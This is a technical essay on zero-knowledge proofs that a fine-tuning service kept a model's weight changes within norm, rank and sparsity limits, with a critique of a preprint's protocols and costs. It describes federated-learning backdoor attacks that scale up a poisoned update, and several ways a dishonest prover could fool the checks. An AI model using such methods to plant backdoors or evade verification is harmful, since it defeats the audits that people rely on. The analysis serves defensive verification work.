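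The remaining danger is wraparound. These proofs use arithmetic modulo a large prime q, so they show only that the two sides of an equation have the same remainder after division by q, even if the sides are not equal. For example, with a small prime, q = 101, and a bound of B = 3, the squares must add up to 9. If a service changes one weight by 45, fifteen times the bound, the square of the change is 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 101. The service can make up the missing 4 with 2² and three zeros, so the equation holds modulo 101 and the change passes the check.

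To prevent this, a second proof shows that no entry is large enough to cause wraparound. In the example, showing that all five numbers are at most 3 would be enough. Their squares then add up to at most 45, which is less than 101, so equal remainders mean equal numbers. The change of 45 fails this check.

For a vector of ℓ entries plus the four extra numbers, *Armadillo* requires every entry to be smaller than √(q/(2ℓ + 8)), which keeps the sum of their squares below q/2. This second proof can be approximate. It uses an existing method that always accepts vectors whose entries are all below a limit and rejects vectors with any entry that exceeds the limit by more than a known factor. Real systems use primes large enough to allow for this factor. With a 252-bit prime and a block of 16.8 million weights, each entry can be as large as about 2¹¹³ before wraparound becomes possible, which is far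 larger than any honest weight would have to be.

### Where norm proofs came from

RoFL (Lycklama and colleagues, 2021) already used exact proofs. It supports limits on both the ordinary norm and the largest single entry, and it builds on Bulletproofs, which are short proofs that can show that a committed number lies in a given range. The client commits to each weight in its update separately and proves a range for each, so the work grows with both the number of weights and the number of bits per weight. ACORN, a later system, used the four-square theorem so that the work no longer depended on the number of bits. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, both exact systems ran out of memory on updates with a million weights, while RiseFL finished.

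Lycklama and colleagues wanted these proofs to stop a malicious client in federated learning from poisoning the model with an oversized update. The server averages the updates from many clients, so one malicious client has to outweigh the rest. In their experiments, a single client planted a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 in a digit-recognition task and by 100 in an image-recognition task. Limiting the update's norm to 4 in the first task and 5 in the second prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. The limits were much less effective against backdoors aimed at rare inputs, such as an unusual way of writing the digit 7, because few honest clients have data that would correct them.

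This success against scaled updates doesn't carry over directly to outsourced fine-tuning. The attacker in the experiments needed a large update because it would be averaged with 29 or 39 honest ones. The insurer's service produces the whole drift itself, so it has no honest updates to outweigh.

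## Proving that the change has low rank

Suppose the insurer's contract limits each matrix's drift to rank 4, and the service keeps its fine-tuned weights secret. A proof that the drift has a small norm can't show that the service complied, because a small drift can have any rank. A matrix has rank at most r exactly when it is a sum of r products of a column and a row, so the service needs to prove that each drift is a sum of four such products.

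### From matrices to polynomials

Shang and colleagues turn this fact into an equation between polynomials. They use the entries of a matrix W as the coefficients of a polynomial in two variables,

P_W(X, Y) = Σ W_ij XⁱYʲ,

with rows and columns numbered from zero. A column times a row then becomes f(X)g(Y), where f takes its coefficients from the column and g from the row. So the drift has rank at most r exactly when there are polynomials f₁, …, f_r and g₁, …, g_r for which

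P_W*(X, Y) − P_W0(X, Y) = f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + f_r(X)g_r(Y).

The proof relies on a polynomial commitment, a short string that fixes a polynomial. The prover can later open it at a chosen point, which means giving the polynomial's value there with a short proof that the value is correct. For one block, the protocol works like this:

1. The service commits to P_W* and to all the f_k and g_k. The provider has already committed to P_W0.
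2. The verifier draws two random numbers x and y. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime q.
3. The service opens the 2r + 2 polynomials at this point.
4. The verifier checks that the two sides of the equation agree there.

A 2 by 2 case is small enough to do by hand. Let W0 have the rows (5, 1) and (2, 7), and let W* have the rows (8, 5) and (8, 15). The drift has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), which is the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4). The service therefore commits to f = 1 + 2X and g = 3 + 4Y. If the verifier draws x = 5 and y = 3, the openings are

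P_W*(5, 3) = 8 + 5·3 + 8·5 + 15·15 = 288,

P_W0(5, 3) = 5 + 1·3 + 2·5 + 7·15 = 123,

f(5) = 11 and g(3) = 15. Both sides come to 165, and the verifier accepts.

If the service had raised the last weight of W* from 15 to 16, the drift would have rank 2, the left side would be 180, and the check would fail. A service that knew the point in advance could have passed by committing to f = 180 and g = 1, so it must commit before it learns the point. The commitment scheme must also guarantee that f contains only X and g only Y. Otherwise the service could use the whole drift polynomial as f and set g to 1.

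Rank checks of this kind are older than the preprint. *Verification Protocols with Sub-Linear Communication for Polynomial Matrix Operations* (2018) includes one for matrices that the verifier can see. The verifier evaluates the matrix at a random point and then computes two matrix-vector products.

### How often a false claim passes

If the drift has rank above r, the difference Q(X, Y) between the two sides of the equation is a nonzero polynomial, whatever f_k and g_k the service chose. The service escapes detection only if Q is zero at the random point.

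This is rare. For a d by d′ matrix, sort Q by powers of X. The coefficient of the highest power is a nonzero polynomial in Y of degree at most d′ − 1, so it is zero for at most d′ − 1 of the q possible values of y. For every other y, Q is a nonzero polynomial in X of degree at most d − 1 and has at most d − 1 roots. The chance that the false claim passes is therefore at most

(d′ − 1)/q + (d − 1)/q = (d + d′ − 2)/q.

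In the altered example, Q = XY, which is zero only if x or y is zero. With q = 101, this happens at 201 of the 10,201 possible points, or 1.97%, and the formula gives 2/101, or 1.98%. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block, the numerator is 8,190, a little under 2¹³, so with a 256-bit prime the chance is about 2⁻²⁴³. A dishonest service therefore gains nothing by retrying in private.

Unlike the norm test, the rank test needs no margin. Under a rank-8 policy, it detects a drift of rank 9 as reliably as one of rank 4,096.

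Shang and colleagues submitted 500 updates of rank 16 under a policy that allowed rank 8, and the verifier rejected all 500. This result is consistent with the theorem but adds little support to it, because 500 rejections alone show only that the verifier probably accepts fewer than 0.6% of such updates. The trial also used a simulated commitment, so it tested the algebra but not the cryptography.

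Their prover finds the factors with a singular value decomposition. For the drift in the example, this gives the column (1, 2)/√5, whose entries are irrational. Even an honest service has to round them before committing, and the rounded factors no longer multiply to exactly the right drift. Gaussian elimination modulo q avoids this problem because it finds exact factors.

The theorem also needs a condition that the protocol doesn't enforce. The test establishes the rank modulo q, which can be lower than the ordinary rank. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 1) and (−1, 10) has determinant 101, so its rank is 2. But modulo 101, the second row is ten times the first, so a rank-1 proof would succeed.

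Limiting the size of the entries closes this gap, as it does for norm proofs. If each entry of the drift is at most 2¹⁶ units, every 9 by 9 determinant within it is below 2¹⁵⁹, so none can be a nonzero multiple of the 256-bit prime q. A proof that the drift has rank at most 8 modulo q therefore also proves that its ordinary rank is at most 8. The same limit is not enough at rank 16, because a 17 by 17 determinant can reach about 2³⁰⁷. The parties would then need a tighter limit on the entries or a larger prime.

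### What the opened values give away

The verifier learns more than the fact that the drift obeys the rank bound, contrary to what Shang and colleagues claim. Any opened value of P_W* is a linear function of the secret weights. In the example, the insurer learned that the secret weights a, b, c and d satisfy a + 3b + 5c + 15d = 288. If it already knew three of them, it could calculate the fourth.

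A hiding commitment scheme doesn't prevent this, because opening a commitment reveals the polynomial's value by design. *zkComposer* (2026) defines opening as an operation that outputs the value together with a proof, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls a scheme hiding if the commitment and its openings reveal nothing "beyond the asserted evaluations". *Info-Commit* (2020) notes that an influential earlier scheme hides the polynomial's values only at points the verifier hasn't queried.

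The preprint's zero-knowledge argument does not account for this. Its simulator picks random f_k and g_k and simulates openings that satisfy the equation. Someone with a copy of W* can calculate P_W*(x, y) and compare it with the value in the transcript, which is correct in a real transcript and almost certainly wrong in a simulated one. They can therefore distinguish the two, which the definition of zero knowledge rules out.

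The insurer can use one leaked number to confirm a guess, though not to recover millions of weights. If it suspects that the secret model is a copy of a file it holds, it can evaluate that file's polynomial at the same point and compare the results. The leak grows if the service reuses its factors. Since 4,096 values determine a polynomial of degree 4,095, 4,096 verifiers who each drew a different point could pool their openings and recover every f_k and g_k. These give the whole drift, and adding the base weights gives W*.

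In the version of the preprint they wrote alone, Shang and Chen say that the prototype obtains zero knowledge through the Fiat–Shamir transform. That transform removes the need for a live verifier but does not hide any information. The prototype's polynomial commitments use KZG, whose basic form uses no randomness, so anyone could check a guess at the weights using only the commitment. *zkLLMPoT* identifies the same weakness in an unmasked commitment of another type.

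The remedy is to keep the opened values committed as well. The service would send hiding commitments to the values, prove in zero knowledge that the values belong to the committed polynomials, and prove that they satisfy the equation. The preprint's norm protocol already handles its projections this way. For rank 4, this adds four multiplication proofs and one check of a sum.

### Why honest adapters fail

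Rounding is a greater practical problem because it rarely preserves exact rank. For example, the update with rows (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.09) has rank 1 because it is the product of the column (1, 0.3) and the row (1, 0.3). Rounding to one decimal place changes the last entry to 0.1. The determinant is then 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, so the rank is 2.

Rounding can change the rank of larger matrices far more. *What You Will Gain By Rounding* (2016) studies the smallest rank of any real matrix that rounds to a given matrix of zeros and ones. For the 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix, which has rank 4,096, this is at most 2. A rank-2 matrix that rounds to it can be built from 4,096 points spaced evenly around a circle, with each entry equal to half the cosine of the angle between two points. The diagonal entries are 0.5 and round up to 1, while all the others are below 0.5 and round to 0.

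Merging a LoRA adapter involves the same kind of rounding. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured its effect when they merged an adapter into NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5 and stored the result in BF16, a common 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. A weight changes only if the update moves it at least halfway to the next storable value, a distance of about 0.2–0.4% of the weight's size. Only 2.6% of the weights changed. After rounding, the change had 34% of the original update's norm and a cosine similarity to that update of about 0.26.

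Sandha and colleagues trained this adapter with a method that accounts for the rounding, but an ordinary LoRA adapter lost the same share. They don't report the rank of the surviving change. In a 4,096 by 4,096 block, the surviving 2.6% would be about 436,000 entries, or roughly 106 per row. Which entries survive depends partly on the sizes of the base weights, which have no low-rank pattern. The rank is therefore very likely in the hundreds or thousands, so an honest service that merged a rank-4 adapter this way could not prove a bound of 4.

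In a more compressed release of the same model, some blocks store each weight in four bits. The adapter changed no weights in those blocks, so their drift is zero and they pass any rank bound, even though the update has disappeared.

An insurer that holds both files can allow for rounding by ignoring small singular values. Shang and colleagues describe their GPT-2 update as having an "effective rank" of exactly 8, a term that usually means the number of singular values left after the small ones are ignored. The polynomial equation has no such tolerance, so a single weight that is off by the smallest unit makes it false. Even if a service keeps its merged weights at high precision, encoding them as whole multiples of a unit rounds them again, which can change the rank. In the small example above, a unit of 0.01 preserves the rank but a unit of 0.1 doesn't.

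### Allowing for a remainder

One repair is to prove that the drift is low-rank apart from a small remainder:

W* − W0 = BA + E.

B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices, and E contains the rounding errors. In the small example, every entry of E is zero except the last, which is 0.01. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs for equations of this form, in which every matrix stays committed. The service must also show that E is small. It can do this with a norm proof or with a range proof on each entry, as *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) does for a committed matrix.

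It is hard to set a rounding allowance that doesn't also permit large changes. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can move each weight by up to 0.00006. In a 4,096 by 4,096 block of such weights, a remainder of 0.00006 in every entry would have a norm of 0.25. The Nemotron adapter had a norm of 0.123, summed over all the matrices it modified. A dishonest service could therefore use the rounding allowance in one block to make an unrestricted change twice as large as that update.

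A stricter proof would show that each stored weight is the correct rounding of the matching entry of W0 + BA. The service could then choose only A and B. But the rounding step varies in size with the weight, so the prover would have to handle every weight separately.

### Committing to the adapter itself

The simpler fix is to leave the adapter unmerged. The service commits to A and B and computes each block's output as W0x + B(Ax). The shapes of A and B bound the rank of the change, so the polynomial test is unnecessary.

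*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses this arrangement to prove that training followed agreed rules. It uses hashes to tie the frozen weights to public commitments and lets training change only A and B. A closeness certificate needs the same link to the base weights and some assurance that the service runs the committed adapter.

Services usually merge the adapter because running it separately adds some delay to each answer. But keeping it separate can preserve the trained behaviour better. *Sol-H3* (2026) compared merged adapters with the original separate one on a video-generation model. Compared with using the separate adapter, the model's first prediction differed by 35% when the merged weights were in BF16 and by 6% when they were in a 32-bit format. The released software merges by default but offers two modes that keep the adapter separate.

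Neither repair limits the size of the change, because scaling up a matrix doesn't change its rank. Even a rank-1 update can be harmful, so the policy needs a norm bound too. This bound is easier to prove if the adapter is unmerged. The squared norm of BA is the sum of the entrywise products of two r by r matrices, BᵀB and AAᵀ. For the earlier rank-1 adapter, with column (3, 4) and row (5, 12), these matrices are the single numbers 25 and 169, and their product is again 4,225. The proof only has to cover the entries of the two factors and a few small matrices, not every entry of the merged block.

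## Proving that few weights changed

Some fine-tuning jobs should leave nearly all of a model unchanged. If the insurer only wants the model to learn a handful of product names, it may want to forbid every other change. A sparsity bound k can do this by limiting the number of weights that change to at most k. Norm and rank bounds can't, because a drift can satisfy both and still change every weight.

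### Marking the changed weights

To prove the bound without revealing which weights changed, the service uses a marking vector u. This has one entry per weight, 1 if the weight changed and 0 if it didn't. The protocol by Shang and Chen works like this:

1. The service commits to W*, to a claimed update Δ′ and to u. The provider has already committed to W0.
2. The service proves in zero knowledge that the entries of u add up to at most k.
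3. It proves that Δ′ is zero wherever u is zero.
4. The verifier draws a random vector r with one number per weight, modulo a large prime q.
5. The service proves that ⟨r, W*⟩ − ⟨r, W0⟩ = ⟨r, Δ′⟩.

Steps 2 and 3 show that the claimed update is sparse, and step 5 shows that it is the whole drift. Shang and Chen's step-by-step description omits half of step 5. The service commits to a total T and proves that T equals the left side. An earlier passage also requires a proof that T equals ⟨r, Δ′⟩, but none of the listed steps provides it. Without that proof, the service could commit to whatever total W* produces, and the check would not show that the claimed update is the whole drift.

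Suppose the policy allows one changed weight, q is 101, W0 is (5, 2, 7, 1) and W* is (5, 6, 10, 3). The drift is (0, 4, 3, 2), so three weights changed. The service admits only the first of these changes and claims Δ′ = (0, 4, 0, 0). If the verifier draws r = (10, 20, 30, 40), the left side is 590 − 340 = 250, which is 48 modulo 101. The right side is 80, so the verifier rejects.

The two sides differ by the dot product of r with the undeclared changes (0, 0, 3, 2), which is 3r₃ + 2r₄. The service escapes detection only if this is a multiple of 101. If r₃ = 30, for example, r₄ must be 56. Each value of r₃ has exactly one matching r₄, so the chance of escape is 1/101.

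The same argument works for any number of weights. If we fix every random number except the one that multiplies a particular undeclared change, exactly one of the q possible values for that remaining number makes the total zero, so a false claim passes with probability 1/q. Repeating the check t times with fresh vectors lowers this to 1/qᵗ, but one check is enough when q is a 256-bit prime. Like the rank test, this check needs no margin.

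As in the norm proof, the service must commit before it learns r. Vectors fixed in advance help only against undeclared changes to a few weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a scheme for auditing training runs, projects the weights onto fixed random vectors and relies on a theorem that any change that leaves every projection the same must alter many weights. A service that wants to retrain millions of weights can still make such a change.

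### Marks that cancel out

Shang and Chen report that the protocol has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ of missing a changed weight beyond the claimed sparsity. Confirming such a low rate directly would take tens of billions of trials, so the figure probably comes from the theorem. The figure holds only if the count of marks is right, but the protocol as written lets the service falsify that count every time.

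No listed step proves that u contains only zeros and ones. In the example, the service could declare the full drift, (0, 4, 3, 2), and commit to the marks (0, 1, −1, 1). The marks add up to 1, the update is zero wherever the mark is zero, and the random check passes because the declared update is the true one. The verifier therefore accepts three changed weights even though the limit is one. By pairing marks of 1 and −1, a service could change nearly every weight in a model and still report a count of zero.

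The remedy is a proof that uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) = 0 at every position, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

Even if every mark is valid, the count can be wrong when it is taken modulo a small prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves language-model outputs using arithmetic modulo the 31-bit prime 2,130,706,433, because numbers of this size make the prover fast. If a service changed exactly 2,130,706,433 weights in a seven-billion-weight model, the count would be zero modulo the prime. Counting each block separately avoids the problem as long as every block has fewer weights than the prime.

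### A statement about every weight

Shang and Chen claim that the verifier's work hardly depends on the size of the model, because the verifier checks the counting and consistency proofs "over at most k active coordinates". But the protocol hides those coordinates from the verifier, so the proofs have to establish that every mark is valid and that the update is zero at every unmarked position, which includes nearly all positions.

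GPT-2's embedding table holds a vector of 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 38.6 million entries in total. The marking vector and r are both the same length as the table. At 32 bytes per number, the verifier would have to generate 1.2 gigabytes of random numbers for a single check. The protocol needs a different kind of challenge and a compact way to prove millions of small equations at once.

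### Replacing the random vector with a few numbers

A structured challenge solves the first problem. Number the four positions in the example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Instead of four random numbers, the verifier draws two, a and b, and both parties compute the four multipliers

(1 − a)(1 − b), (1 − a)b, a(1 − b), ab.

For a = 3 and b = 5, these are 8, −10, −12 and 15. Multiplying the four expressions by the entries of a vector and adding the results gives a polynomial in a and b, called the vector's multilinear extension. It has degree at most one in each variable and returns the original entries when a and b are 0 or 1. If the service has committed to this polynomial, it can prove the value at (3, 5) with a single opening. A vector with 38.6 million entries needs 26 random numbers, because 2²⁶ is about 67 million and zeros can fill the unused positions.

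Choosing r this way slightly raises the chance of error. For the undeclared changes (0, 0, 3, 2), the polynomial is 3a(1 − b) + 2ab = a(3 − b), which is zero if a = 0 or b = 3. This happens for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs (a, b), or about 2%, compared with 1% for a fully random r. In general, the chance of error rises from 1/q to at most log₂(n)/q for n weights.

The structured challenge also makes Δ′ unnecessary. The service can instead prove two equations for every position i:

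uᵢ(1 − uᵢ) = 0 and (W*ᵢ − W0ᵢ)(1 − uᵢ) = 0.

The first equation makes every mark 0 or 1, and the second rules out a change at any unmarked position. Checking them requires multiplying the values at each position and then taking a weighted sum of the products. Opening the polynomials for u, W* and W0 at a random point and multiplying the results isn't enough, because valid marks can fail that test. For example, the valid marks (0, 1, 0, 0) have the value −10 at (3, 5), so u(1 − u) there is −10 × (1 + 10) = −110, not zero.

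### Checking the sum one variable at a time

The sum-check protocol lets a prover establish the value of such a sum without the verifier adding up the terms. For the marks (0, 1, 0, 0), the multilinear extension is U(x, y) = (1 − x)y. The multipliers for a = 3 and b = 5 also come from a polynomial, (5x − 2)(9y − 4), which gives 8, −10, −12 and 15 at the four positions. The service has to show that

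F(x, y) = (5x − 2)(9y − 4) · U(x, y) · (1 − U(x, y))

adds up to zero over the four positions. It takes two rounds, one per variable:

1. The service adds up F over y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x as a variable, and sends the result, p(x) = 5x(1 − x)(5x − 2). The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 0. It then draws a random x, say 2, and computes p(2) = −80.
2. The service sends F with x fixed at 2, which is s(y) = −8y(1 + y)(9y − 4). The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = −80, draws y = 3, and computes s(3) = −2,208.
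3. The service opens U(2, 3) = −3. The verifier computes F(2, 3) = 8 × 23 × (−3) × 4 = −2,208, which matches.

(The check works the same way modulo 101, where −2,208 becomes 14.)

If the true sum isn't zero, the correct p fails the first check, so the service has to send a different polynomial. Both have degree at most 3, so they agree at no more than three values of x. The service therefore still has to defend a false claim in the next round unless the verifier draws one of those values, as *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains for polynomials of any degree. The verifier also has to check the degree, which *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) identifies as essential to the soundness proof. Without a degree limit, the service could send a polynomial that agrees with the correct one almost everywhere.

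For the GPT-2 table, the service can combine the two equations by multiplying the second by a random number and adding it to the first. One sum-check of 26 rounds then covers all the positions, after which the service opens u, W* and W0 at a single point.

Counting the marks takes one more opening. Setting every variable to ½ makes all the multipliers equal, so the polynomial for u gives the average mark, and multiplying that by 2²⁶ gives the count. The service keeps this value committed and gives a range proof that the count is at most k. In total, four openings replace a check of 38.6 million positions.

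Solberg bounds the error of a sum-check by the number of variables times the degree, divided by q, the size of the field from which the verifier draws its challenges. Here that is 78/q. The structured challenge adds 26/q and combining the equations adds 1/q, which makes 105/q in total. With a 256-bit prime this is about 2⁻²⁴⁹. With a 31-bit prime it would be about one in 20 million, and a service that could retry in private would soon succeed in cheating. Solberg avoids this by drawing the sum-check challenges from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, which would put the error here near 2⁻¹¹⁷.

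As in the rank proof, the messages and openings reveal combinations of secret values, so the service has to mask them and keep the opened values committed. *Sable* does neither, so it currently suits only models with public weights, though Solberg plans to add zero-knowledge layers. Solberg estimates that using it for a secret model would reveal every weight after about 19,000 proofs.

All this saves work for the verifier, but the service still has to process every position. Thaler (2025), in *Sum-check Is All You Need*, divides most of a prover's work into committing to data and proving that the data is well formed. Committing to the marking vector can take little work. In a Pedersen-style commitment to a whole vector, each zero contributes a factor of 1, so the service only has to compute factors for the marked positions.

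### Entries, rows or blocks

Prefix tuning and soft prompts, which Shang and Chen pair with the sparsity bound, train extra vectors that the model processes along with the user's text. Both methods leave the base weights unchanged, so the drift is zero and an honest service would pass with k = 0.

Shang and Chen instead recommend setting k to the number of prefix tokens times the length of each vector. For 20 vectors of length 768, that is 15,360. An honest service doesn't need this allowance, and a dishonest one could use it to change 15,360 base weights. The certificate also doesn't cover the added vectors, which can affect every answer, so the insurer would need a separate commitment to them.

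A bound on entries fits poorly even where fine-tuning does change the embedding table. The revised preprint certifies GPT-2's table at k = 200, but retraining the vector of a single token can change all 768 of its entries. The insurer's product names would break this limit at the first name. Counting changed rows, one per token, describes the job better:

| Change to GPT-2's embedding table | Changed entries | Changed rows |
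|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt stored outside the table | 0 | 0 |
| One token's vector retrained | up to 768 | 1 |
| One entry changed for each of 200 tokens | 200 | 200 |
| Merged rank-4 adapter | up to 38.6 million | up to 50,257 |

A limit of 200 entries rejects the retrained vector but lets a service tamper with 200 different tokens by changing one entry for each. A limit of one row accepts the retrained vector and rejects that tampering. A row limit also bounds the rank, since a drift confined to five rows has rank at most 5, however many entries changed.

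Shang and Chen propose counting changed rows for embeddings and changed output channels for image models, but they use the same symbol for the row limit as for the entry limit. The two limits need different proofs. To count rows, the service commits to one mark per row and proves that every entry in an unmarked row is unchanged. This shrinks the marking vector from 38.6 million entries to 50,257 and its polynomial from 26 variables to 16, but the sum-check must still cover every weight in the table.

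For methods that retrain whole matrices, Shang and Chen suggest setting k, the limit on changed weights, to the total number of weights in the modules that the service may modify. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 16.8 million. But their protocol treats the whole model as a single vector, so the service could leave that matrix alone and spread 16.8 million changes over the others. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. It can leave most stored weights unchanged, but even a small share of several billion weights is a large number of permitted changes.

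The policy is safer if it names the blocks or rows that may change. The marks are then public, so the service only has to prove that the drift is zero everywhere else, which takes one random check and no marking vector. This also stops the service from choosing which weights to alter, which matters because some backdoors need very few changed weights.

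## What the proofs cost to make and to check

The service needs computing time to make a proof, and the insurer has to download and check it. In the revision of their preprint, Shang and colleagues report proof sizes and times for single blocks of 1,024 by 1,024 to 8,192 by 8,192 weights. A norm proof is 67 KB and takes 0.39 milliseconds to check, a rank proof is 2.2 KB and takes 0.02 milliseconds, and a sparsity proof is 15 KB and takes 0.10 milliseconds. Larger blocks take the service longer to prove, and a 4,096 by 4,096 block takes about 19 seconds. Shang and colleagues put the same job at about 11 hours with Groth16, a general-purpose proof system from 2016.

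The times for the paper's own protocols come from a Python prototype on an Apple M-series computer. The prototype commits to vectors with SHA-256 hash trees and only simulates KZG, the polynomial commitment that the rank proof relies on.

### What the prototype leaves out

With real KZG, the verifier checks an opening by computing pairings, which are operations on two elliptic-curve points that let it compare products of numbers it can't see. Kavousi, Seres and Wang (2026), in *Proof of Source of Funds*, measured about 1.5 milliseconds for a complete Groth16 check on an Apple laptop. Three or four pairings account for most of that time, so one pairing takes several tenths of a millisecond. Their curve, BN254, is usually somewhat faster than BLS12-381, the curve in the first version of the fine-tuning preprint.

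The published time of 0.02 milliseconds doesn't measure the cryptography. A KZG check needs at least two pairings, no matter how many openings the verifier combines into it, and these take longer than that. A real rank check would probably take a millisecond or more, though the insurer would hardly notice the difference.

The proof sizes are more believable. At rank 8, the service opens 18 polynomials. Each requires a 48-byte commitment, a 32-byte value and a 48-byte opening proof, so all 18 take 2,304 bytes, close to the reported 2.2 KB. Keeping the opened values secret would make the proof larger.

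The first version, which Shang and Chen wrote alone, reports quite different measurements. It describes a 32-core server with an A100 graphics processor and a real KZG library. The block-level figures compare as follows:

| Proof | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 20–40 KB, 14 ms to check | 67 KB, 0.39 ms |
| Rank | 4–10 KB, 5 ms | 2.2 KB, 0.02 ms |
| Sparsity | 3–5 KB, 9 ms | 15 KB, 0.10 ms |
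| General-purpose proof | over 1 GB | 192 bytes, 3.2 ms |

The reported time for the rank check fell by a factor of 250 between versions, from 5 milliseconds to about 0.02 milliseconds. The earlier figure is more realistic because 5 milliseconds is enough time for several pairings.

The revision reduced the reported size of the general-purpose proof by a factor of about five million, and the new figure is right. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) describes SNARKs, which include Groth16, as having proofs of constant size, and Kavousi and colleagues produced one of 196 bytes. A gigabyte is too large for a Groth16 proof but could be the size of the prover's key.

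For a transformer with seven billion weights, the first version also gives totals of 3.8 MB for the proof, 8.2 minutes to make it and 310 milliseconds to check it. The revision omits these figures. They were hard to reconcile with the block-level ones, because Shang and Chen say the total covers thousands of block proofs. Checking even 2,000 proofs one after another at 5 milliseconds each would take 10 seconds, so the verifier must have combined checks or spread them over many cores.

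One of the listed optimisations is also unsafe. The prototype saves time on norm proofs by storing each random vector's inner product with the base weights. This helps only if several proofs use the same vectors, but reusing them would let a service choose a drift that the proofs don't detect.

### Does checking take longer for larger models?

Shang and colleagues claim that the amount of computation needed to check a proof doesn't depend on the size of the matrix. Whether this is true depends mainly on the commitment.

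To commit with a hash tree, the service hashes each weight and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string, the root, remains. To open one weight out of 16.8 million, it sends the weight and 24 hashes, which take up 768 bytes. But a projection depends on every weight, and hashes can't be combined into a commitment to a sum, as Pedersen commitments can. Shang and Chen commit with hash trees, but the inner-product arguments they describe for the projections need Pedersen-style commitments.

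*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that uses plain hash trees. It checks a path of neurons through the model in about 12 milliseconds. A client that holds only a commitment must also receive the weights along the path, which reveals them to the client and doubles the proof size from about 1.7 MB to 3.4 MB. The protocol wouldn't work for a norm bound, because it wouldn't detect a large change to a single weight off the path.

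The work of rebuilding the norm protocol's random vectors also grows linearly with the number of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block, the 40 vectors take up 84 MB at one bit per sign. To rebuild them in 0.39 milliseconds, the verifier would have to generate more than 200 GB per second, and it would still have to use them. For a model with seven billion weights, the vectors take up 35 GB, which is more than the two model files combined at two bytes per weight. Sending a short seed instead of the vectors reduces communication, but the verifier still has to rebuild the vectors from the seed.

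Three kinds of commitment avoid such linear work, provided that the challenge consists of a few random numbers and not a full-length random vector.

**KZG** openings stay short and quick to check as the polynomial grows, but the prover needs a reference string with one curve point per coefficient, or about 800 MB for a 4,096 by 4,096 block. Whoever generates the string learns a secret number that would let them forge proofs, so the insurer has to trust that they deleted it.

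**Row commitments** need no such trust. *zkLLMPoT*, which proves how well a hidden model scores on an auditor's test data, arranges each table of numbers as a rectangle and commits to its rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block, the verifier combines 4,096 row commitments instead of handling 16.8 million separate numbers, so its work grows only with the square root of the number of entries. This layout suits the rank test because evaluating a matrix polynomial at (x, y) multiplies the rows by powers of x and the columns by powers of y.

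**Hash trees over encoded data** need neither elliptic curves nor a trusted setup. Suppose a block has two weights, 3 and 4. These are the values of the line 3 + X at X = 0 and X = 1, and the service commits to the line's values at X = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the second weight were 7, the line would be 3 + 4X and the values would be 3, 7, 11 and 15. The two lists agree only at X = 0, because two different lines meet at most once.

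The service encodes n weights as 2n values of a polynomial, and changing any weight changes more than half of those values. A verifier that opens a hundred random positions will almost certainly notice if the service switches to different weights. Solberg uses such a code in *Sable*. During the sum-check protocol, the prover repeatedly folds the encoded list in half, and the verifier checks a few random positions of each fold. The drawback is that the proof is large, at 134.8 MiB for a 32-billion-weight model and 4,096 tokens.

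The norm proof can use any of these commitments if it adds up the squares with a sum-check instead of using random projections. For example, the drift (3, 4) has the multilinear extension D(x) = 3 + x. The service claims that the squares add up to 25 and sends the polynomial p(x) = (3 + x)². The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 9 + 16 = 25, draws a random x, say 5, and asks for D(5). The answer is 8, and the verifier checks that 8² equals p(5) = 64.

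A block of 16.8 million weights takes 24 such rounds and one opening each of W* and W0. The result is exact, so the policy needs no margin. But the service must prove that no entry is large enough to cause wraparound. To keep the norm secret, the service would commit to the total and give a range proof that it is at most the squared bound.

A model with 32 layers and seven large matrices in each needs 224 block proofs. At the revision's sizes, these total about 0.5 MB for rank and 15 MB for norm. Doubling the number of layers would double these totals, unless the service combined the proofs.

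### Is Groth16 really so slow?

Groth16 expresses a statement as a list of constraints, each roughly one multiplication of secret values. *ZK-Flex* (2026) divides the prover's work into three stages: computing all the secret values, doing polynomial arithmetic, and computing long sums of elliptic-curve points. Proving time therefore depends mostly on the number of constraints.

Kavousi and colleagues proved 25.7 million constraints in about 37 seconds on their laptop, or roughly 700,000 per second. A norm bound on a 4,096 by 4,096 block needs one constraint per weight to square the drift and perhaps 17 more per weight to show that the entry fits in 16 bits, for a total of about 300 million. At the laptop's speed, proving them would take just over seven minutes, assuming it had enough memory. A 19-second proof would then be about 20 times faster, rather than about 2,000 times.

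An 11-hour proof at the same speed would contain about 1,600 constraints per weight. The circuit might need that many if it also recomputed a conventional hash of all the weights, because such hashes take many multiplications to express. A demonstration circuit for one of them, Keccak, took 187,881 constraints. But a service that wanted a fast proof would choose a commitment that works outside the circuit, as the specialised protocols do.

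Faster hardware narrows the gap further. *ZKProphet* (2025) lists many projects that have sped up Groth16's main operations on graphics processors and custom chips. One disadvantage of Groth16 is that the parties must repeat its setup for every new circuit. The setup took Kavousi and colleagues about 17 minutes.

The 19 seconds would also change with real cryptography. On an A100, *zkLLMPoT* takes 124 to 142 seconds to commit to a billion weights, or a little over two seconds for a 4,096 by 4,096 block, and opening the commitment takes additional time. A specialised proof in well under a minute is therefore realistic, at least on a graphics processor.

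### Provers for models with billions of weights

Several recent systems prove that a committed language model produced a particular output. This is harder than proving a closeness certificate, because the proof has to follow every layer's computation and not only compare weights. The following figures are from 2026 publications:

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
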